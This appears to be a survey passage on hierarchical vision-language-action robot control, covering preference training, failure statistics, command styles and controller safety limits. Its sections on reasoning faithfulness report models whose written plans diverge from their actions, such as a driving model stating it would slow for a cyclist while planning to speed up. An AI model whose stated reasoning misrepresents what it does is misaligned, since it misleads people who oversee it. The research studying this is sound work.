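A person who can't label the right skill may still be able to watch two runs and choose the better one. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, calls this a natural extension of hierarchical imitation. The usual model assumes that if two runs have total rewards R₁ and R₂, a person prefers the first with probability

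exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the rewards are 2 and 1, the chance of choosing the option with the higher reward is about 73 per cent. Software can work backwards from many such choices to estimate the rewards. A method called PIPER does this for the planner, then trains the planner by reinforcement learning on the estimated rewards.

Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, skip the separate reward model. Their method, DIPPER, trains the planner directly to make the commands in the preferred run more probable than those in the other one. To discourage commands that the arm can't carry out, it gives each command l the score

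β log π_H(l | s, g) + λ(V* − V)

where V is the value the current motor policy can expect from the command, V* is the value the best possible motor policy could expect, and β and λ are settings. Training raises the preferred run's total score above the other run's. If the arm falls well short of its best on a command, the second term is already large, so training doesn't need to make that command as probable.

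Taken literally, this penalises commands that the arm has yet to master, not impossible ones. If no arm could reach a goal, V and V* would both be about zero and the second term would disappear. A wiping command that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, when 90 per cent is possible, would be penalised heavily, although wiping is exactly the skill that training could improve. The penalty would shrink as the arm improved. Singh and colleagues also found that if λ is too large, the planner keeps proposing trivial goals and never completes the task.

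In tests on four simulated tasks, DIPPER improved on earlier methods by up to 40 per cent on the harder ones, which involved moving objects and using a kitchen, though several of those methods did better in a simple maze. DIPPER also outperformed a version of itself without the feasibility term and a version of PIPER without one of its usual components.

To save effort, these tests used software instead of people to compare runs. The software chose whichever run spent more steps at the final goal. Singh and colleagues argue that such preferences don't become outdated, because a stored label doesn't change when the motor policy does. But the runs came from an earlier motor policy. If the software once chose a successful push over a failed wipe, that comparison will keep training the planner to push, even after the arm has become good at wiping.

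A human comparison can have the same problem if the person judges which run went better, because that depends on how well the arm currently performs. A preference between outcomes, such as wanting the counter wiped rather than the spill pushed aside, will still hold after the arm improves. To use such a preference, the planner also needs an up-to-date estimate of how often each skill works.

Feedback can also be divided between the levels from the start. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) uses people's written specifications to create separate reward functions for the high-level and low-level policies. A person could ask the robot to move the glass before wiping, which concerns the order of skills, and to wipe gently, which concerns the movement. If the robot then wiped too hard, the low-level reward would fall, but the planner would not become less likely to choose wiping.

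## When the robot's motion does not follow its stated plan

Feedback on plans and commands changes what the robot does only to the extent that the motor policy follows those commands. For example, a person may ask the robot to wipe a table gently, and the planner may pass the request on word for word. But if the motor policy's training data never included the word "gently", the robot will probably press just as hard as if the command were "wipe the table".

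*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* describes a robot arm whose motor policy had never learned the word "screw". The arm had to put a screw on a plate, and its planner, Google's Gemini 3.0, could only send commands that named the next step. When Gemini sent "grasp the screw", the arm picked up some corn. Gemini had it release the corn and repeated the command, but the arm picked up the corn again, and later a mushroom. Gemini diagnosed each error correctly but had no command that would fix it.

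The scene can also affect which way a motor policy moves, even when the policy was trained on the wording of the command. When the same kind of policy receives "move left" with an empty gripper, the arm typically moves left and down, towards something it could pick up. If it is holding something, it might move left and up, towards a container. This probably reflects the training recordings, in which a robot moving left was usually about to pick up an object or put one in a container. This tendency is useful when the person wants the only object on the left, but if there are two, the arm may go for either.

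Other commands leave out the speed, force or path. An arm can follow "pick up the cup" perfectly and still swing a full cup over a laptop. Longer commands could specify some of these details, but they are harder to predict correctly, as with RT-H's language motions.

### How many failures involve the words

In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) compared four motor policies on a two-armed robot and also ran two of them in simulation. They reviewed 180 failures and labeled each one only with the earliest error that led to it.

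| Earliest error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Gripper badly placed for the grasp | 32% |
| Object released at the wrong time or place | 18% |
| Gradual drift during a long task | 15% |
| Robot did something other than the instruction | 10% |
| Position misjudged from the camera images | 9% |
| Planning and movement out of step | 6% |
| Words misinterpreted | 6% |

About one in six failures involved language, and half came from a bad grasp or release. In one recorded case, the robot was told to put a sponge in a pot but started its dish-cleaning routine instead. That routine also uses a sponge, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the mistake to patterns in the training data.

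These tests probably understate the problem. One of the four policies, ACT, doesn't take instructions, so it can't misinterpret them. Another, π0, was trained separately for each physical task. A robot trained only to clean dishes will clean dishes whatever the instruction, so it will appear to follow instructions when asked to clean a dish.

In a simulated test with coloured cubes, the policy π0 picked up the blue cube about 75 per cent of the time when the instruction was "pick up blue cube". When the instruction was to put the blue cube on top of the red one, it picked up the blue cube only about 35 per cent of the time, although both tasks start with the same grasp. The result suggests that a person who adds detail to a command can make the robot worse at a step it could already do. π0 dates from 2024, and newer models may handle the longer instruction better.

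### Whether written reasoning matches the movement

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act. In embodied chain-of-thought, which Zawalski, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model first writes a plan, the current step, the next movement and the positions of objects. A person can read this text to see what the robot is apparently about to do.

On one set of tasks with a real arm, *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* reports a success rate of 77.5 per cent for embodied chain-of-thought and 50.5 per cent for OpenVLA, the model it builds on. But a version that trained on written reasoning and wrote none while running reached 69.4 per cent. About 19 of the 27 points gained can therefore come from training alone, with no text to direct the arm. The other eight could be chance, since each rate has a standard error of about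 four points.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model selects its action. Reasoning can have one of these properties without the other. A model may write a sensible explanation for a movement it would have made anyway.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found a different mismatch, in which the plan is correct but the movement is wrong. They trained a VLA to alternate between writing plans and acting in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. On familiar tasks, 100 per cent of its written plans were correct, and most failures came from the actions. In one example, the plan correctly named the soup, so a person reading it would have approved it, but the gripper went to the cream cheese.

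The most detailed measurements come from self-driving cars, whose models also turn camera images and written reasoning into movement. Foutter and colleagues had a model describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then output a path. They checked five links, including whether the description fitted the scene and whether the path matched the named manoeuvre. A run counted as consistent only if all five held. The table shows results for about 20,000 recorded scenes in Germany, where the model hadn't been trained.

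| Training | Path fits the named manoeuvre | All five links hold | Average error in the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | 60.1% | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Plus a reward for accurate paths | 73.6% | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Plus rewards for accurate paths and consistency | 82.5% | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The consistency reward came from a second model, Pinocchio, trained to judge each link. The reward made the text and the path match much more often but slightly reduced accuracy. Nearly four runs in ten still failed at least one check. The improvement is somewhat uncertain because Google's Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final results. On a sample of 100 runs, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of four human reviewers 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the link.

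### Editing the words to see what changes

Agreement between text and motion doesn't show that the text caused the motion. A stricter test is to change the text and see whether the motion changes with it. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness this way. Suppose the reasoning has steps z₁ to z_K, and someone replaces step k with z′. In a faithful model, the probability of each action a is then

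P(a | do(z_k = z′), o, earlier steps) = average of P(a | z_K)

The average runs over the later steps that would follow from z′, and "do" means someone set the step by hand. If a person overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right, and the camera image o shouldn't keep it in its lane.

They consider this test impractical to use directly in training, and their consistency checks can't replace it, because a model could pass all five while computing its path in some other way. They did, however, edit 66 scenes, using an image model to insert a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, that should have changed both the text and the path. The car trained for consistency got both right in only 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5, an existing driving model, so the difference is weak evidence. The path of the car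 trained for consistency suited the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 18.2 per cent, so it sometimes avoided a hazard without a proper explanation.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) forces a robot's model to act after the first i steps of its reasoning and measures how far that action is from the one it produces after all the steps. A large difference suggests that the action depends on the missing steps. The difference was notably small even with no reasoning at all, so the action was apparently largely determined before the model wrote anything. The paper attributes this to the model having started out as OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. The measure is imperfect because an action can also change simply because the model has never had to stop halfway through its reasoning, whatever the missing text contained.

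The HiVLA experiments come closer to editing the words directly. Yang and colleagues corrupted a growing share of the planner's commands, or of the boxes it draws around target objects, and measured how often the simulated robot still completed its tasks.

| Share corrupted | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 83.3% | 78.5% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 59.8% | 57.0% |
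| Commands | 83.3% | 69.3% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 12.0% |

Success fell almost in proportion to the share of corrupted commands, so this motor policy depends heavily on the commands it receives. It may have managed the last 12 per cent by responding to the scene. A robot can fail after a wrong command without doing what the command asked for, so failure alone doesn't show that it followed the command. A stronger test would replace "pick up the red block" with "pick up the green block" and count how often the arm picked up the green one.

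The policy depended much less on the boxes. It still succeeded 57 per cent of the time when every box was in the wrong place, because it could find the target in the full image. Yang and colleagues rightly present this as robustness to the planner's mistakes. But if a person moved a box to correct the robot, the same robustness could lead the policy to ignore the correction.

Editing the robot's stated plan helps only when the plan is wrong. Wu and colleagues, citing embodied chain-of-thought, note that someone outside the model can easily correct a bad plan. In their own tests on familiar tasks, however, the plans were already right, so there was nothing to correct.

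### Commands that point as well as name

One remedy is to give the planner, or the person, more ways to say the same thing. The motor policies in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, called Steerable Policies, accept six styles of command:

- the whole task, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- the next step, such as "reach for the carrot"
- a movement, such as "move left"
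- a trace, which lists points in the image for the gripper to pass through
- a point, such as "grasp the object at [x, y]"
- a combination of these

The researchers expanded 38,000 ordinary task labels for an existing set of robot recordings into nearly two million commands, without collecting any new movements. They argue that a robot that has wiped a table with the towel on the left has already learned how to grasp a towel and how to move left, and lacks only the words to use those abilities separately.

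In one test, a person chose the commands and could change them at most once every two seconds. With all six command styles available, the arm succeeded nearly every time, whereas people correcting YAY Robot by voice soon reached the limit of its motor policy. With only one style, results depended on the task. Points and traces worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the policy could follow them without having learned the objects' names. Movement commands worked best when the task involved left and right. Task and step commands were reliable for familiar objects but were not the best in any category.

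Gemini 3.0 could also use this variety. On a set of harder tasks, it achieved 84 per cent of the possible progress when it could choose the style of command, and 64 per cent when it could only name the next step. On the screw task, the figures were 80 and 30 per cent. The planner learned from its failures within a run, switching to a movement command when pointing led the arm to the wrong banana.

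The policy still sometimes picked up an object it had just put down, because the object's position suggested a grasp. The method also needs varied demonstrations. If every demonstration in a dataset shows the same objects being handled in nearly the same way, new labels can't teach the robot to do anything else. None of the six styles specifies speed or force. A trace specifies a path only in a flat image, so it doesn't specify the gripper's height.

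HiVLA's boxes serve a related purpose. The software cuts the boxed area out of the full-resolution image so the motor policy gets a close-up. It also tells the policy where in the scene the close-up came from, which matters when there are three identical bells. Yang and colleagues compared several versions on nine simulated tasks:

| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| H-RDT, a similar motor policy without boxes | 70.6% |
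| HiVLA with boxes and the overall instruction | 78.7% |
| HiVLA with boxes and a command for each step | 83.3% |

The boxes therefore seem to account for about eight points and the step-by-step commands for about five. On a real arm, HiVLA picked up and placed a cup in 21 of 30 attempts, and H-RDT did so in four. When the arm had to pick the right cup out of three, HiVLA succeeded in six of 30 attempts and H-RDT in none. Marking the right cup with a box helps, but HiVLA still failed most of the three-cup attempts.

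### Training words and motion to agree

More styles of command don't guarantee that the arm will follow them. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) try to train the agreement between command and movement directly, using recordings of an arm that pushes coloured blocks around a table. They train a model to score how well a command fits an image and a movement. The planner and motor policy then produce several command-movement pairs for the same situation, and the planner is trained to prefer the highest-scoring pair to the lowest-scoring one.

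The resulting movements were about as close to the recorded ones as those from ordinary supervised training, with an average squared error of 0.045 compared with 0.046. The commands matched the human labels less closely, and ROUGE, one measure of shared words, fell from 0.405 to 0.300. This stage is attractive because it needs no new labels from people.

It is hard to tell from these results how closely the motor policy follows its commands. Its error with human commands was 0.043, barely lower than with the planner's. Wulff and colleagues interpret the similar errors as evidence that the planner's commands are useful. The errors could also be similar because the motor policy makes little use of its command, since it also receives the overall instruction. The cosine similarity between predicted and recorded movements was close to zero in every version, which suggests that none of them predicted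 the direction of movement well. The paper reports no task success rates.

The method also changes only the planner. If the arm tends to push the green block when the command names the red one, the planner can get a better score by naming the green block. Its commands then describe the arm's behaviour more accurately, which helps a person watching the robot but not one who wants the red block moved.

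Wu and colleagues check the motion before the robot carries it out, without changing the training. The VLA writes the next step of its plan, then proposes several action sequences. The software predicts the outcome of each, and a separate vision-language model picks the sequence that best matches the written step. This improved success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks and by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on new combinations of skills.

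The check can only choose among movements the policy produces. If each of K proposed movements independently has probability p of matching the plan, the probability that at least one matches is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With ten proposals, that is about 97 per cent when p is 0.3 but under 10 per cent when p is 0.01. The method therefore suits an erratic policy better than one that has never learned the command. It also needs good predictions, which came from copies of the simulator in these tests. No such copy exists for a real kitchen.

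### What a person approves when they approve a command

Suppose a planner proposes "hand over the knife" and a person approves it. They have agreed to the object and the recipient, but not to the path of the blade, which doesn't exist yet because the motor policy generates each short stretch of movement just before the arm makes it. The runtime check in *Do What You Say* might not catch a dangerous path. If the written step mentions only the handover, a movement that ends with the knife in the recipient's hand can match it even if the blade passed close to their wrist.

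Asking the robot to explain itself isn't a safeguard, because its explanation may not match its motion. In one of the edited driving scenes in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a cyclist appeared in the road. One model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without braking.

Limits on speed, force and distance work differently, because they apply to the movement itself. The controller, the software that drives the motors, receives the action the motor policy has requested and works out whether it would break a limit. If so, the controller can stop the arm or substitute the nearest action that is allowed:

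a_safe = the action closest to a_requested for which speed ≤ v_max, force ≤ F_max and distance to the person ≥ d_min

This holds regardless of what the planner wrote or how badly the motor policy misinterpreted it, as long as the sensors measure the person's position correctly.

The limits depend on one another. An arm moving at speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate b, travels vt + v²/(2b) before it stops. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared (both invented), an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 20 centimetres to stop. At a quarter of that speed, it needs about 3 centimetres. If a person is walking towards the faster arm at 1.5 metres per second, they cover 45 centimetres before it stops, so the controller has to start braking when they are 65 centimetres away.

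The robot can't hand someone a knife from 65 centimetres away, so during a handover the controller has to relax the distance limit and rely on low speed and low force. Low force protects against a padded gripper much better than against a blade, and a controller that measures only force can't distinguish the two. Twenty newtons spread over ten square centimetres of padding is a gentle push, but the same force on one square millimetre of steel produces a thousand times the pressure.

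Someone could add a rule for this, such as keeping the blade pointed away from the person throughout the handover. The controller can enforce such a rule only if the vision-language model correctly identifies the object as a knife and locates its sharp end, so even a strict limit in the controller can depend on the model's judgement.

Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini Robotics divides safety roughly by level. Conventional low-level controllers handle collision avoidance and limits on contact force, while the models are expected to judge whether an action is safe in its context. The company also released ASIMOV, a set of test questions about hazardous situations, to measure that judgement. A good score is useful, but it only shows how well a model answers questions, and the robot's motion may not match those answers. For example, a model can correctly answer that people should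 receive knives handle first, and the motor policy can still hand over a knife blade first.

The effect of a complaint also depends on which part of the system handles it. If a person says "you came too close to me with that", the planner might respond with a command such as "move the knife away", which the motor policy may not have learned. If the software instead raises the minimum distance, d_min, whenever the robot is carrying something sharp, the arm stays farther away, starting with its next movement and without retraining. But the robot then can't hand anyone a knife until somebody lowers d_min.
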